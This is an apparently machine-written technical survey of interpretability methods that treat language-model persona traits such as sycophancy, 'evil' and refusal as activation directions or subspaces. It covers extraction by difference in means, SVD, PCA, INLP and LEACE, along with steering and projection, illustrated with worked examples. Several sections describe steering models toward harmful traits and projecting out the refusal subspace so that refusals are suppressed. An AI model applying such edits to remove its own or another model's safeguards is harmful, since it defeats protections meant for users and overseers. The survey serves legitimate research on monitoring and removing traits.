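# Persona and behavioural traits as multi-dimensional subspaces of language model activations

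## Traits as directions and as subspaces

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. Companies train such models further to make assistants, which have recognisable habits. They refuse some requests, may flatter users, and will play a character when asked. A stable tendency like these is a trait, and a character made up of several traits is a persona. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside trained models, can detect traits in a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, and can strengthen or weaken traits by changing those numbers. Most of this work represents each trait as one direction in the space of activations. A growing share, mostly from 2025 and 2026, uses several directions for a trait, which together span a subspace.

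The question of whether a trait has one dimension or several is ambiguous because the literature uses "multi-dimensional" for at least four different claims. Distinguishing them requires some formal definitions.

### Activations and the residual stream

A model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers of fixed length) for each one. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update using information from the current vector and earlier tokens, then adds it to the vector. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) explains this process plainly. The running vector is called the residual stream, and its state for one token at one layer is an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every possible next token.

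Llama-3-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, represents each token as a vector of 4,096 numbers, called an activation, at each of its 32 layers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore produces 3,200 activations, or about 13 million numbers. Few of these numbers mean anything on their own. Models seem to represent more concepts than a vector has entries, so a concept is usually a pattern across many entries. Such a pattern is called a direction. The projection of an activation h onto a direction u of length one, written h·u, is the sum of the products of their matching entries. It measures how far h extends along u, and for a trait's direction it serves as a score.

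### One direction per trait

The usual way to find a trait's direction starts from contrast pairs: two matched inputs or responses, one showing the trait and one not. Average the activations on each side at a given layer and subtract:

v = mean(h⁺) − mean(h⁻)

This is the difference in means. Topic and wording occur on both sides, so they mostly cancel. The trait remains, along with anything else that reliably accompanies it in the pairs, such as longer answers or a warmer tone.

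Two interventions use the result. Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activations as the model writes, with a coefficient c that sets the strength (a negative c weakens the trait):

h ← h + c·v

Projecting out, also called ablation, deletes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction, where u is v scaled to length one:

h ← h − (h·u)u

Suppose an activation had only two entries, (3, 4), and the trait's direction were (1, 0). Steering with c = 2 gives (5, 4), and projecting out gives (0, 4). Steering adds the same amount to every activation, but the amount that projecting out removes depends on the activation, because it removes the whole component along the direction, which is 3 here.

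In *Persona Vectors* (2025), Runjin Chen and colleagues automated this recipe, and much later work on traits has copied their procedure. Its input is a trait and a plain-language description of it. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn reran the procedure on the small model Llama-3.2-3B for a tool that shows people what personality their custom chatbot is likely to have.

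1. A language model writes five pairs of system prompts, the standing instructions that a chatbot receives before a conversation. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other for its opposite. For empathy, one prompt called for compassion and close listening, the other for detachment and attention to facts alone.
2. The same language model writes questions that give the trait room to show, for instance how to support a friend who has just lost a job. Karny and colleagues used 40; the original protocol has 20.
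3. The model under study answers every question under every system prompt, which gave 400 responses.
4. A judge, here a language model from a different company, scores each response from 0 to 100 for the trait. Responses to the positive prompts stay in if they score above 50, and responses to the negative prompts if they score below 50.
5. For every response that remains, the activations are averaged over all its tokens, separately at each layer.
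6. The mean of the negative responses is subtracted from the mean of the positive ones. This leaves one persona vector per layer.

Researchers then have to pick a layer. *Persona Matters* (2026) used one at about half the model's depth, and *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) used layer 20 of the 28 in Qwen 2.5-7B.

The judge in step 4 matters because a model does not always comply when a prompt asks it to be unpleasant, and an average over responses that never showed the trait carries little information about it. Geng, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Personality Representations in Humans and LLMs*, found that a trait word alone often failed to produce answers for negative traits. They got around this by also naming a fictional character, such as Petyr Baelish from *Game of Thrones* for "cunning".

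Chen and colleagues tested their vectors by steering the model with them. With the "evil" vector added, the model began to write about unethical acts; with the "sycophancy" vector it flattered the user, and with the "hallucination" vector it made things up. So the vectors affect behaviour, though steering with them can also weaken some of the model's general abilities. But these results don't show that a trait has only one direction. A difference in means gives exactly one vector per layer whatever the underlying structure, so the method could not have found a second direction even if one existed.

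### Why expect a direction at all

All this assumes the linear representation hypothesis. In the version that Elhage and colleagues popularised in 2022, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025, and rightly complain that it has no fixed meaning. A strong version holds that all features are directions. Known counterexamples contradict it, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false", while allowing that directions approximate many features well over a useful range. A weak version holds only that some features are directions, which no counterexample could refute.

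Lee and colleagues propose stating the hypothesis for one feature at a time, in a named model, at a named layer, on a named dataset. Their best argument for this comes from a model trained on the board game Othello. Probes, which are small classifiers trained to read a label from activations, could tell black pieces from white ones with only 62–75% accuracy. When researchers changed the labels to "my piece" and "your piece", accuracy rose to 99%, so the low accuracy came from the choice of labels, not from the lack of a linear representation. Trait words such as "sycophantic" also come from human vocabulary, and they may not fit a model's categories any better than "black" and "white" did.

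A subspace is the set of all vectors formed by scaling and adding a chosen set of directions. Its dimension, or rank, is the smallest number of directions needed to form it. A line through the origin has dimension one, a plane through it has dimension two, and the whole activation space of Llama-3-8B has dimension 4,096. A trait that needs a plane is still linear in a broad sense, but not in the narrower sense that requires every feature to be a single line. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) notes that the field has not settled which sense is right.

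### Four claims under one word

**Several behaviours share a name.** Lee and colleagues give the example of "gender", which one study took to mean the difference between "king" and "queen" and another took to mean the bias in how a model continues a sentence about a nurse. There is no reason to expect a single direction to represent both. The same doubt applies to a trait such as sycophancy, since agreeing with a false statement and praising a bad poem are different behaviours. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for personas. Every elicitation method produced a vector that worked for steering, but different methods brought out different facets of the persona. On this view, a trait takes up several dimensions because its label covers several behaviours, and each behaviour would have its own single direction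 if it were labelled separately.

A model can write the information behind a single behaviour along several directions, and later layers can use any of them. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) allowed for this in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* when they edited a model's representation of weekdays. Other parts of the activation might also have encoded the original day, so they replaced everything outside the edited subspace with its average.

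Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted persona vectors at many points in the training of OLMo-3-7B, an open model. The earliest usable vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final vector for the same trait, an angle of more than 70 degrees, yet they still steered the finished model. Redundancy, meaning two separate directions for one trait, would explain this, but the result doesn't establish it because overlap between the vectors would explain it too. Pushing along the early vector also pushes along the final one at about 0.3 of the strength. The early vectors generally steered less strongly than later ones, which fits overlap at least as well as redundancy.

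**The trait varies in kind, and no single scale captures it.** This is the most demanding claim, because it requires what Engels and colleagues call an irreducible feature. A feature is reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts that vary independently, as latitude and longitude might, or into parts that are never active together, as with breeds of dog. Otherwise it is irreducible. Two behaviours that share a name but vary independently are therefore reducible, however many directions a researcher finds for them.

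Their main example is the days of the week, which lie in order around a circle in the activations of GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B 49 sums such as "Two days from Monday is", of which Mistral solved 31 and Llama 29. They then moved the activation for "Monday" to another day's place on the circle. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the entire activation did, so these two models use the circle to work out the answer.

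Researchers now disagree about whether the circle represents time continuously. Engels and colleagues found that the activation for "very early on Monday" shifted towards Sunday, and took this as a sign that it does. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "notably dusty", moved the activations about as far. Pushing an activation halfway round the circle to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in a direction off the circle changed it by one to two hours. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a ring, with nothing meaningful between them.

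That still leaves two dimensions, since arranging seven days in a ring takes a plane either way, but it weakens the idea that every point in a fitted subspace corresponds to some shade of the concept. Gupta and colleagues add that weekdays are themselves discrete, so a graded quantity may behave differently. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* raises a further worry by showing that rings of months can arise when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional. A trait would qualify under this third claim if, for example, the kinds of humour were arranged in a plane and no scale from less to more could order them. Engels and colleagues found few interpretable features of this type and could not say why, so a claim that a trait is irreducible needs more evidence than a plot that appears to show it.

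**Many traits together fill a small space.** This can be true even if each trait has exactly one direction. Geng and colleagues extracted directions for 385 trait scales, such as warm–cold and precise–vague, from Qwen 2.5-7B, where an activation has 3,584 numbers. They then computed the principal directions, which capture most of the variation among the 385. The first accounted for 37% of the variation and the second for 22%. If the 385 directions were unrelated, the top two would together account for about 1%. One of the two separates competent from careless characters, and the other separates warm from hostile ones. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) applies the same kind of analysis to 240 traits. Neither result shows whether warmth alone has one dimension or several, because both methods assign each trait a single vector at the start.

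### What changes for monitoring and for removal

Monitoring a trait requires a score that rises when the trait appears. Karny and colleagues get one before the chatbot has written anything, by projecting the activation at the last token of its system prompt onto the persona vector. One readable copy of the information is enough for monitoring, even if the model stores it in several places. Removing the trait is harder because it means deleting every copy that later layers use. If the removal is incomplete, the behaviour may continue as before, even though the score along the deleted direction is zero by construction.

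When several behaviours share a name, a single direction can detect them fairly well but remove them poorly. Suppose two behaviours have perpendicular directions of equal length, and the contrast pairs mix them equally. The difference in means then points midway between the two. Projected onto it, each behaviour registers at 71% of its full strength, which is enough to detect that one is present but not to tell which. Projecting out that midway direction still leaves 71% of the length of each behaviour's vector.

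An irreducible trait would be difficult even to monitor. On the weekday ring, two different days can have the same score along any one axis, so a second axis is needed to tell them apart. Where many traits fill a small space, editing one risks changing others. Deleting the direction for "friendly", for example, will probably also change "kind" and "forgiving".

A probe may also read a trait that the model doesn't use. GPT-2 has the weekday circle too, but it solved only 8 of the 49 weekday problems, about what guessing would give. Lee and colleagues therefore want anyone who claims a linear representation to specify whether they mean what a probe can read or what the model uses, which only an intervention can establish.

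Finally, the best direction for reading a trait may not be the best one to remove. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) separates the vector along which a model writes a feature from the vector that reads it most cleanly, using the features "cat" and "happy". Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the model writes "cat" as (1, 0) and "happy" as (0.6, 0.8). Because the two overlap, a clean probe for "cat" has to ignore "happy", as (0.8, −0.6) does. Projecting that probe's direction out of a pure "cat" activation leaves (0.36, 0.48), which is a weaker version of "happy". Projecting out the writing direction (1, 0) instead removes "cat" completely and doesn't change the reading of a clean probe for "happy". With well-matched contrast pairs, a difference in means estimates the writing direction. A trained probe tends towards the reading direction, so it is better for monitoring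 but, in this example, worse for removal.

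## Estimating a trait's subspace at each layer and projecting it out

A difference in means discards the variation of individual contrast pairs around their average, which would contain any evidence that a trait has a second direction. To estimate a subspace, researchers start from the same recorded activations but wait longer before combining the pairs.

### The contrast matrix

First choose a layer and run the model on n contrast pairs, recording the activation of every token. Then reduce each side of each pair to a single vector, either by averaging over its tokens or by taking the last token alone. Subtract the vector without the trait from the vector with it,

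δᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻

and stack the n differences as the rows of a matrix. If an activation has d entries, the matrix has n rows and d columns. Wang, Miehling and colleagues (2026), in *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models*, call it the contrast matrix. Their 200 pairs gave a matrix of 200 rows and 4,096 columns at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The number of pairs sets a ceiling, because n rows cannot span more than n dimensions, however varied the trait is.

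Whether to average activations over tokens or use only the last token's depends on where in the text the trait shows. *SYNC* (2026) averages over the whole response, on the grounds that a persona belongs to the whole response rather than to any one token. The first few words of a response usually determine whether it is a refusal. *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) uses the last token of the prompt, just before the model begins its answer.

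Malik and ElSherief (2026), in *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection for Modulation*, average activations over the whole prompt, before the model starts to answer. For a persona that uses emoji, this gave them stronger control over the emoji than taking the last token or averaging over the words of the persona instruction alone, and it disturbed the content of the answers about as little as those alternatives did. They made this comparison for only one persona at one layer. Averaging over the prompt also picks up the wording of the persona instruction along with its effect, because the prompts with the persona contain words that the others lack.

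How positive and negative examples are paired doesn't affect the mean difference, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, but it does affect the individual rows of the matrix. If a request about bombs is paired with a request about bread, their difference includes the change of topic, and a method that looks for the main directions among the rows may return directions that represent topics. Wang and colleagues used both unmatched and matched data. For the refusals that safety training produces, they compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, which have no natural partners. For refusals in general, they had a model both refuse and comply with the same harmless question, so the topic cancels within each row.

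### What each estimator takes from the matrix

Suppose four pairs have the three-dimensional differences (2, 1, 0), (2, −1, 0), (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0). Every difference is 2 along the first axis, but the sign varies along the second. The usual estimators give quite different results for these differences.

| Estimator | Result for the four differences |
|---|---|
| Mean row | (2, 0, 0) |
| Singular value decomposition, uncentred | (1, 0, 0) with 80% of the squared size, then (0, 1, 0) with 20% |
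| Principal component analysis, centred | (0, 1, 0) with all of the variance |
| K-means with two clusters | (2, 1, 0) and (2, −1, 0) |

The mean difference has the best theoretical backing. Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, proved that adding it to the activations without the trait brings them closer to their partners with the trait, in average squared distance, than adding any other single vector. They also compared estimators on Llama-7B-Chat, using multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, and the mean performed best on all seven. For refusal, steering with the mean produced the intended answer 90% of the time, against 80% for a trained classifier's weights and 64% for the first principal component of the differences. For self-awareness questions, the figures were 80%, 36% and 32%.

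The theorem shows which single vector is best, but not whether one vector is enough. The error left by the best vector is the spread of the pairs around their mean. In the example this is 1 per pair, out of an average squared length of 5, but the theorem doesn't limit how large it can be.

Singular value decomposition (SVD) finds the direction along which the rows have the largest total squared projection, then the best direction perpendicular to the first, and so on. The four rows contribute 4 × 2² = 16 along the first axis and 4 × 1² = 4 along the second, which gives the 80% and 20% in the table. Here the first direction is the shift that all pairs share, and the second is how the pairs differ. The shared shift doesn't always come first. If the differences were (1, 2, 0) and (1, −2, 0), twice each, SVD would put (0, 1, 0) first with 80% and the shared shift second, so a researcher who kept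 only the top direction would lose the shift.

A singular direction also has no preferred sign, since (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0) are equally valid. The sign doesn't matter when projecting out, because that removes the whole line, but in steering it determines whether the trait grows or shrinks. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) chooses each direction's sign to agree with the mean difference. That rule doesn't determine the sign of the second direction in the example, which is perpendicular to the mean difference.

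Principal component analysis (PCA) runs the same search after subtracting the mean from every row. In the example, this leaves (0, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 0), twice each, so the shift along the first axis is gone before the search begins. Im and Li point out that if every pair differed by exactly the same vector, subtracting the mean would leave only zeros, and there would be no first component. When they plotted activations for corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction), the examples with and without the trait separated along the mean difference but overlapped along the principal component.

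Wang and colleagues saw something similar for refusals that come from safety training. On Llama-3.1-8B, K-means and uncentred SVD gave effective control. On Qwen2.5-3B, centred PCA did too. One possible reason is that the Qwen pairs differ mainly in how strongly they show refusal, in which case the spread lies along the same line as the shift and centring does little harm. Centred PCA is useful for describing how pairs with the same trait differ from one another. Taking the mean as the first direction and then adding the centred components recovers the full plane in the example.

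K-means sorts the rows into k groups and returns the average of each. With one group, this is the mean of all the rows. With two, it separates the pairs that move up the second axis from those that move down, and the two averages span the same plane as the SVD. Each average comes from actual pairs, so a researcher can read those pairs to see what kind of response they contain. However, the averages overlap (those in the table are 53 degrees apart). Wang and colleagues also note that a solution with three groups need not contain the solution with two, so going from two directions to three may replace the whole set.

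A fifth approach decomposes averages instead of individual pairs. For each behaviour, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, computed the mean difference in each of nine datasets, one of arithmetic problems and eight of simple facts. They scaled the nine means to length one, stacked them as rows and applied SVD. A feature specific to one dataset, such as the digits in the arithmetic problems, appears in only one row and tends to end up in a minor direction. But averaging first discards the variation within each dataset. If all nine datasets contained the four differences of the example, each would contribute the same row, (1, 0, 0), and SVD would miss the disagreement along the second axis.

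### Iterative nullspace projection

The weights of the classifier in Im and Li's comparison also give a direction. Im and Li explain that this direction often resembles the mean difference because the first step of training, starting from weights near zero, points almost exactly along it. Later steps can move away from it, especially when there are few examples. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) used this kind of direction to find a whole subspace. They designed iterative nullspace projection (INLP) to remove attributes such as gender from word vectors, and it needs only labelled activations, not matched pairs.

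1. Train a linear probe to tell the activations with the trait from those without it. Its weights form a vector w.
2. Project w out of every activation. What is left lies in the probe's nullspace, the set of vectors whose dot product with w is zero, so this probe can no longer tell the two groups apart.
3. Train a new probe on the projected activations. Nothing remains along w, so the weights of the new probe are perpendicular to it.
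4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common label.
5. Collect the weight vectors from all the rounds. Together they span the estimated subspace.

Each round removes one dimension if the label has two values, and can remove several if it has more, because each value then needs its own weight vector. Ravfogel and colleagues warn that multiplying the projections together round after round accumulates rounding errors. They instead add up the projectors onto the individual weight vectors and compute the nullspace of the sum, which contains exactly the vectors that every projector sends to zero.

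Malik and ElSherief applied this method to personas. They ran 350 maths problems through a model twice, once with an instruction such as to use emoji and once with a neutral instruction, and trained logistic probes to tell the two sets of activations apart. Earlier work had capped the number of rounds at 100 to avoid deleting unrelated information from shorter vectors. They removed the cap and continued until the probes' accuracy fell to 50%.

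### Projecting out several directions

When the directions are perpendicular and have length one, the formula for a single direction can remove them one at a time, in any order. For example, if the activation is h = (3, 2, 5) and the two directions from the SVD are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), removing the first gives (0, 2, 5), and removing the second from that gives (0, 0, 5).

With overlapping directions this procedure fails. Suppose a researcher uses the K-means averages instead, which span the same plane. Projecting (2, 1, 0) out of h gives (−0.2, 0.4, 5). Projecting (2, −1, 0) out of that gives (0.12, 0.24, 5), which still has something along (2, 1, 0), because the second removal put some of it back. The general formula avoids the problem by handling all directions at once. Put the k directions as rows in a matrix V, and let

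P = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁺V

h′ = (I − P)h

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged, and P is the projector, which returns the part of a vector that lies in the subspace. From right to left, Vh gives the dot product of the activation with each direction, (VVᵀ)⁺ corrects these dot products for overlap between directions, and Vᵀ converts the corrected values back into a vector. The superscript + denotes the pseudoinverse, which equals the ordinary inverse when the directions are independent and is still defined when one of them is redundant.

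For the two K-means averages, VVᵀ has 5 on its diagonal (the squared lengths) and 3 off it (the dot product of the two). The formula then gives a P that keeps the first two entries of any vector and sets the third to zero, so h′ = (0, 0, 5), the same as with the SVD directions. Any set of directions that spans the subspace gives the same result. When the rows of V are perpendicular and have length one, VVᵀ is the identity and P reduces to VᵀV, which is the form Vennemeyer and colleagues use.

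### Restoring the neutral average, and scaling

Projecting out sets the activation's part in the subspace to zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose object that zero has no special meaning there. Ordinary activations often lie far from the origin, and the usual level of a behaviour in a model is seldom none, so a value of zero may be one that the model hardly ever produces. Their correction puts back the part of a neutral average that lies in the subspace. They state it for one direction, and with m for the neutral average it extends to several:

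h′ = h − Ph + Pm

If the neutral average is (1, 0, 4) and we remove only the first direction from h = (3, 2, 5), plain projection gives (0, 2, 5). The corrected version gives (1, 2, 5), because 1 is the normal value along that axis when the trait is absent. The two versions may differ little in most models, but Marshall and colleagues found that plain projection of the refusal direction in the recurrent model Hermes Eagle RWKV v5 reduced its output to strings of digits and fragments, while the corrected version left it able to write coherent text.

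They then add a chosen multiple α of the mean difference. Setting α = 0 puts the trait at its average level in the examples without it, and α = 1 puts it at its average level in the examples with it. In the worked example, α = 1 returns the original activation, (3, 2, 5), because its first entry was already typical of the trait. Ordinary steering adds the same amount whether or not an activation already shows refusal, so the outcome depends on the prompt. In Llama 3 8B, the combined edit largely removed that dependence, most fully at α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, slightly outside the range from 0 to 1.

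Marshall and colleagues compute the neutral average from harmless prompts, which the model normally answers. That is a reasonable baseline for refusal. But the contrast pairs for persona vectors usually set a trait against its opposite, such as compassion against cold detachment. Restoring the average of the negative side would then make the model detached, when the aim was only to stop it being unusually compassionate. Activations from plain prompts, with no instruction either way, would be a better baseline.

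Malik and ElSherief use a second variant, which scales the part in the subspace by a coefficient b:

h′ = h + (b − 1)Ph

Setting b = 1 changes nothing, b = 0 removes the part in the subspace, b = 2 doubles it and b = −1 reverses it. For the first direction of the example, b = −1 turns (3, 2, 5) into (−3, 2, 5). Scaling was designed for cases where the prompt already calls for a persona and the aim is to turn it up or down. The adjustment is proportional to the strength of the existing signal, so scaling can do little to create a trait that isn't already there.

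Scaling also measures from zero, so the objection from Marshall and colleagues applies here too. An activation at the neutral value of 1 shows no unusual amount of the trait, yet setting b = 2 would double that value to 2. Measuring from the neutral average instead, with h′ = h + (b − 1)P(h − m), leaves such an activation unchanged. For h = (3, 2, 5), this version gives (1, 2, 5) at b = 0, the same result as the correction above. At b = −1 it gives (−1, 2, 5), a milder reversal than the (−3, 2, 5) produced by scaling from zero.

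### Why each layer needs its own basis

All of these calculations take place at one layer, and the result doesn't carry over to the others. Each layer adds its own output to the residual stream, so the direction that represents a trait can change between layers. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared two behaviours in Qwen3-30B, agreeing with a user's false claim and agreeing with a true one. The leading directions for the two had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10 and about 0.07 by layer 25. The study didn't compare either direction with itself across layers, but at least one must have changed, because the angle between them did.

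The meaning of a direction can also change from layer to layer. In those early layers the model represents agreement of any kind, so projecting out the direction for agreeing with falsehoods would also remove honest agreement.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* uses one basis shared across layers to compare personas across subject areas. It stacks the differences from 12 prompt pairs at each of 24 layers into a 288-row matrix and keeps the top four directions. To edit activations, it fits a separate set of four directions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30. A pooled basis can make a trait appear to have more dimensions than it has at any single layer. If a trait had exactly one direction at every layer, but that direction turned through a right angle between the first layer and the last, the pooled basis would need two dimensions to represent it.

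Even with a basis for every layer, we still have to choose which layers to edit. *Persona Matters* used the same middle layer for all seven of its traits. Marshall and colleagues also edit a single layer near the middle, chosen by inspecting the results, and report that a bad choice either has no effect or makes the model write nonsense. They edit every token at that layer, so later layers receive only edited activations.

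After an edit at one layer, later layers can rebuild the trait from whatever information remains. For example, if the refusal direction is removed at layer 12, the model may still represent that a request is harmful, and later layers could compute refusal again from that. This is a reason to edit a range of layers, each with its own basis. Wang and colleagues project out the trait's subspace across the middle third of the model, roughly layers 11 to 21 of the 32 in Llama-3.1-8B.

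The layer where a probe best detects a trait is a poor guide to where an edit will work. In Qwen3-30B, probes could easily detect excessive praise by layer 8, but steering had an effect only from around layer 20. Researchers therefore often try many layers and keep the one with the largest effect, which risks choosing a layer whose effect was large by chance. Wang and colleagues chose the steering layer and strength on one set of prompts and measured the effect on another.

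### How many directions to keep

Researchers use at least four criteria to choose the number of directions. These criteria measure different things and give different numbers even for the small example above.

Under the explained-variance criterion, researchers add directions until the directions account for a chosen share of the variation in the matrix, say 90%. In the example, uncentred SVD needs two directions because the first accounts for only 80%. The count describes the collected data, so more varied pairs can raise it without any change in the model. The criterion can also leave out a direction that the behaviour depends on if that direction accounts for little of the variation.

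The share of variance that a few components explain also depends on the number of vectors in the matrix. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that three components held more than 90% of the variance among direction vectors for the Big Five personality traits in every model tested. With one vector per trait, the five vectors span at most four dimensions after centring, so even orthogonal vectors of equal length would have 75% of their variance in the first three components. The result is therefore less striking than it sounds. It also describes the space that the traits share, not the dimension of any one trait.

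The participation ratio does without a threshold. It uses the eigenvalues λ of the covariance matrix, which are the amounts of variance along each principal direction:

PR = (Σλ)² / Σλ²

The ratio is 1 if all the variance lies along one direction, and k if k directions share it equally. Eigenvalues of 8, 1 and 1 give 10² / (64 + 1 + 1) = 100/66, or about 1.5. The ratio measures how evenly the variance is spread, but it is a poor guide to how many directions to delete. With one eigenvalue of 90 and ten of 1, the ratio is about 1.2, although eleven directions carry variance.

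Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, computed the ratio at each of the 94 layers of Qwen3-235B, using its activations for 1,000 persona descriptions. They centred the activations first, so moving every persona by the same amount leaves the ratio unchanged. This suited their purpose of detecting whether harmful training confines the personas to fewer dimensions, as distinct from shifting them all in a dark direction. But a shared shift matters when removing a trait, and the centred ratio misses it. In the worked example, the centred ratio is exactly 1 because the centred data vary only along (0, 1, 0), which is the wrong direction to remove first. Without centring, the ratio is about 1.5.

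INLP gives a third count, the number of rounds before probes fall to chance. This measures how many directions a particular kind of probe can read in particular data, and it can be too high. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single projection along a mean difference hid gender in word vectors from linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP. The difference between reading and writing directions can explain this. In the earlier "cat" example, projecting out the probe's direction left part of the activation behind, and a second round of INLP could find that remainder even though the model wrote "cat" along only one direction.

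The stopping rule also depends on which examples test the probe. Malik and ElSherief ran 350 problems with and without a persona, which gives 700 activations of 4,096 numbers each in Llama-3-8B. A linear classifier can almost always separate 700 points in that many dimensions, whatever their labels, so accuracy on the training examples would stay perfect for many rounds after any real signal was gone. Only accuracy on fresh examples is a sensible basis for stopping. Malik and ElSherief report ranks from 18 to 36 at layer 20, and some of those rounds may have removed directions that separated only the training examples.

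The count can also be too low. Suppose that in the worked example, all the activations without the trait are at the neutral average, (1, 0, 4), and those with it are at (3, 1, 4) and (3, −1, 4). After one round removes the first axis, the two groups have the same mean, and a logistic probe does no better than chance. By this criterion the trait has one dimension, but a nonlinear probe would still detect it from the second entry, which is 1 or −1 when the trait is present and 0 when it isn't.

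Only the fourth criterion measures the model's behaviour. Wang and colleagues built subspaces of one, two, three and five directions, and tested whether each increase made steering better at inducing refusal and projecting out better at suppressing it. They define the steering dimensionality as the number of directions beyond which adding more stops helping. Finding it takes a lot of work, because the model has to generate new responses for every candidate rank and a judge has to score them.

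The curve may flatten because the subspace is complete, or because the next direction that affects behaviour is much further down the list, since SVD and PCA order directions by singular value or variance, not by behavioural effect. The score can also stop improving because projecting out more directions damages the responses. Wang and colleagues count a suppressed refusal as a success only if the response is coherent, and on Qwen2.5-3B, projecting out three or five directions began to make responses incoherent, which lowered the score.

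*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (2026) searches for the best rank by weighing the change in the trait against the loss of coherence. It tested 43 configurations, including controls, with ranks from 4 to 256 and several steering strengths. But it computes its subspace from the model's activations on 500 prompts rather than from contrast pairs, and uses it to filter the steering vectors before applying them. The best rank in such a search is therefore a setting for how tightly to confine the steering, and doesn't measure the number of dimensions in a trait.

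## Testing a removal and measuring its damage to general capabilities

After projecting out a subspace, researchers need to check whether the trait is gone and what else the edit changed. They can't use the score along the deleted directions, because it is always zero. A better test is to train a new probe on the edited activations, and its result depends heavily on which direction they deleted.

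### Probe directions and mean differences

Suppose an activation has two entries, and the average activation with the trait exceeds the average without it by (2, 1). Within each group the entries vary independently, with a variance of 1 in the first and 0.01 in the second. The second entry is the better guide to the trait, because the groups differ there by 10 standard deviations, compared with 2 in the first. The best linear probe divides each difference by that entry's variance, so its weights are proportional to (2, 100), and it almost never makes a mistake.

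Projecting out (2, 100) deletes little more than the second entry. The groups still differ by about 2 in what remains, with a spread of 1, so a new probe classifies about 84% of activations correctly (assuming bell-shaped variation and groups of equal size). Projecting out the mean difference, (2, 1), instead leaves only the direction (1, −2). The groups have the same average along that direction because 1 × 2 − 2 × 1 = 0, so a new linear probe does no better than chance.

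Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) gave a general proof in *LEACE* that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average activation. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear probe's average output over a group equals its output at the group's average activation. If all groups share one average activation, the probe therefore gives them all the same average output. Under a convex loss, such as the one used in logistic regression, outputs that vary around an average do no better than the average itself, so the probe can't beat a constant guess.

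Linearly erasing a label with k values takes at most k − 1 directions, so a label with two values, such as trait present and trait absent, takes only one. The number of directions that INLP removes therefore doesn't measure a trait's dimension. When Belrose and colleagues erased 18 parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an older language model, their method lowered the rank of the activations by 17. Twenty rounds of INLP lowered it by 360, and a probe could still do better than always guessing the most common part of speech. The ranks that Malik and ElSherief report for their personas call for the same caution, because deleting one mean difference would have kept new linear probes from detecting any one of those personas, at least on the activations used to compute that difference.

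The theorem doesn't show that traits have one dimension, either. In the earlier example, a trait covers two behaviours with perpendicular directions. Projecting out the direction midway between them leaves part of each behaviour's direction, and these two parts point in opposite directions and cancel in the average. A new probe for the shared label then falls to chance, even though the model can still represent both behaviours.

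### Mean projection and LEACE

Researchers call the deletion of mean differences by ordinary projection mean projection. Belrose and colleagues proposed a different edit, least-squares concept erasure (LEACE), which also equalises the averages but changes the activations as little as possible in mean squared distance. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the mean difference there, and reverses the rescaling. For a two-valued label, this reduces to

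h′ = h − [w·(h − μ) / (w·δ)] δ

where δ is the mean difference, μ is the overall average activation and w holds the weights of the best probe. LEACE measures the trait along the probe's direction and subtracts it along the mean difference, so it uses the reading direction and the writing direction each for its proper purpose.

In the example, an activation might exceed its group's average by 1 in the first entry, which is ordinary variation within the group. LEACE changes this deviation to about (0.96, −0.02), preserving almost all of the variation. Mean projection changes it to (0.2, −0.4), which shrinks the original variation to a fifth and adds a deviation in the second entry of four times that entry's usual spread. Both edits work equally well against linear probes, but mean projection does more damage.

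This advantage may not carry over to behaviour. In preliminary experiments on refusal, Marshall and colleagues found that LEACE gave no better control than their simpler correction, and often worse.

### What a linear probe can miss

A linear probe at chance is weaker evidence of removal than it seems. Equal average activations with and without the trait guarantee chance performance only for probes trained with a convex loss, and *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a score can still rank examples correctly when the averages are equal. Suppose every activation without the trait scores 0, while 90% of those with the trait score 1 and the other 10% score −9. Both groups average zero, but an example with the trait outranks one without it 90% of the time.

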